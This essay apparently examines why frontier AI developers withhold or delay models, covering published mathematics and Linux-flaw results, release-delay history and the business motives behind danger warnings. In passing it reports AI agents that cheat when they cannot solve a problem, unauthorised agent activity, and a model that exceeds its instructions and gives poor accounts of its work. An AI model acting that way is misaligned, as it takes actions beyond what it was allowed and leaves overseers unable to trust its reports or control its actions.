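A very capable model might be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product. If it speeds up work on the next model, selling it gives competitors the same help. GPT-6.2 Astra is a test of this idea because OpenAI sold it even though it was the company's first released model to meet the High threshold for helping to improve AI systems. However, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, so OpenAI may have kept a better research assistant for itself.

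Governments can also ask a developer to wait, as the US government did with GPT-5.6. For a time, OpenAI gave only vetted partners access to the model. By September, customers were using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Such requests depend on the developer wanting to stay on good terms with the government, so they would be less likely to work on a foreign company.

### Publishing the results instead of the model

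A developer can keep a system private and still get public credit for its work, as OpenAI did with its mathematics model. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts that the unreleased model had produced. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. An Anthropic mathematician has since used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

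Mathematics suits this approach because people can check a proof without using the model that wrote it. Maintainers can likewise check a software flaw by reproducing it. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and prepared patches for 948 potential flaws at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. Medical or business advice would be much harder to check.

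Some people expect more of this. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. Some want to stop training new ones. One proposal is to keep the best models inside the companies and sell products based on them for science, mathematics and business.

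That would help against misuse, because outsiders could not give the model arbitrary instructions, but it would help much less against loss of control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face attack supports this. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

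OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes stricter rules for models the company has not released. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, monitors every internal use that involves tools, and requires a safety review before staff can use a research model and another before customers can. Outsiders still learn little about an unreleased model from the results it produces that are published. A mathematician who verifies one of its proofs doesn't learn what the model does when it can't solve a problem, which is when OpenAI's agents began to cheat.

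Developers seem unlikely to keep a very capable system completely secret while they depend on customers and investors to pay for the next model. They are more likely to sell the system's work, or access to a weaker version, for some time before they let anyone else use the system directly.

### How long the public has waited

| Model | Start of restricted use | Public access | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
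| GPT-2 | February 2019, when OpenAI announced it | November 2019 | About nine months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when OpenAI finished training it | March 2023 | About seven months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, followed by Fable 5 | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 63 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Later that month, for paying users | Days |

The delays get shorter down the table, but four cases are too few to establish a trend, and the delays aren't all measured the same way. GPT-4's is counted from the end of training, while the others are counted from an announcement or a limited release. Anthropic's staff had been using early versions of Mythos Preview since 24 February, and counting from then would make that delay 105 days. Fable 5 was also a new model, and Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview itself to the public.

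The table also leaves out models that never reached the public, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. If developers started to withhold most of their best models but released the rest quickly, the average delay in a table like this would fall even though the public had access to fewer of the best models.

The public also didn't get everything that the first users had. Fable 5 and the standard version of Astra came with safeguards against hacking, so most people still don't have the models' full abilities. They may get them only when somebody publishes an open model that is just as good. By contrast, OpenAI eventually published the weights of GPT-2.

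### Warnings that are good for business

Closed developers can profit from calling their models dangerous, because the claim advertises the models' power and supports restrictions on the free models that compete with them. In October Altman said AI was finding "insane" flaws in computer hardware, and described open models that people run on their own machines as a security risk. The News International's *Sam Altman says AI is finding ‘Insane’ hardware-level bugs we never expected* reports that critics also complain that calling AI too powerful to contain shifts responsibility away from the developer when something goes wrong.

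Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called fears about unreleased models a distraction. It also notes that Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its share sale, yet proposed a safety law that would apply only after 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The prospectus is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes, because companies list remote dangers in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The proposed law gives critics a better argument, since a company that feared extinction might be expected to ask for a law that applied before anyone died.

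But a motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. A company that sells burglar alarms profits from warnings about burglary, but anyone can check those warnings by counting burglaries. Huang has a motive too, because Nvidia sells more chips if AI development continues at full speed.

Outside tests support part of what OpenAI says. The UK AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra among the most capable models at hacking. The testing company Irregular found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. But no model solved Irregular's 15 hardest challenges, and thezvi reads Irregular's results as showing no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. So the hacking ability is real, though it may not be growing as fast as OpenAI's own tests suggest. These tests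 provide little evidence about whether anyone can contain such models.

Decisions that cost money are also better evidence of a developer's reasons than interviews. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and went without its best new product for seven weeks while competing with Anthropic for business customers. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model that exceeds its instructions and gives poor accounts of its work would also have annoyed those customers.

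The conflict of interest can also favor release, because a company about to sell a model benefits from saying that its safeguards work. Most of the figures on Astra's safeguards come from OpenAI. Several of the employees Mills spoke to thought their executives no longer understood how serious the dangers were, and those with direct knowledge of the unreleased models feared that the companies would put profit before safety.
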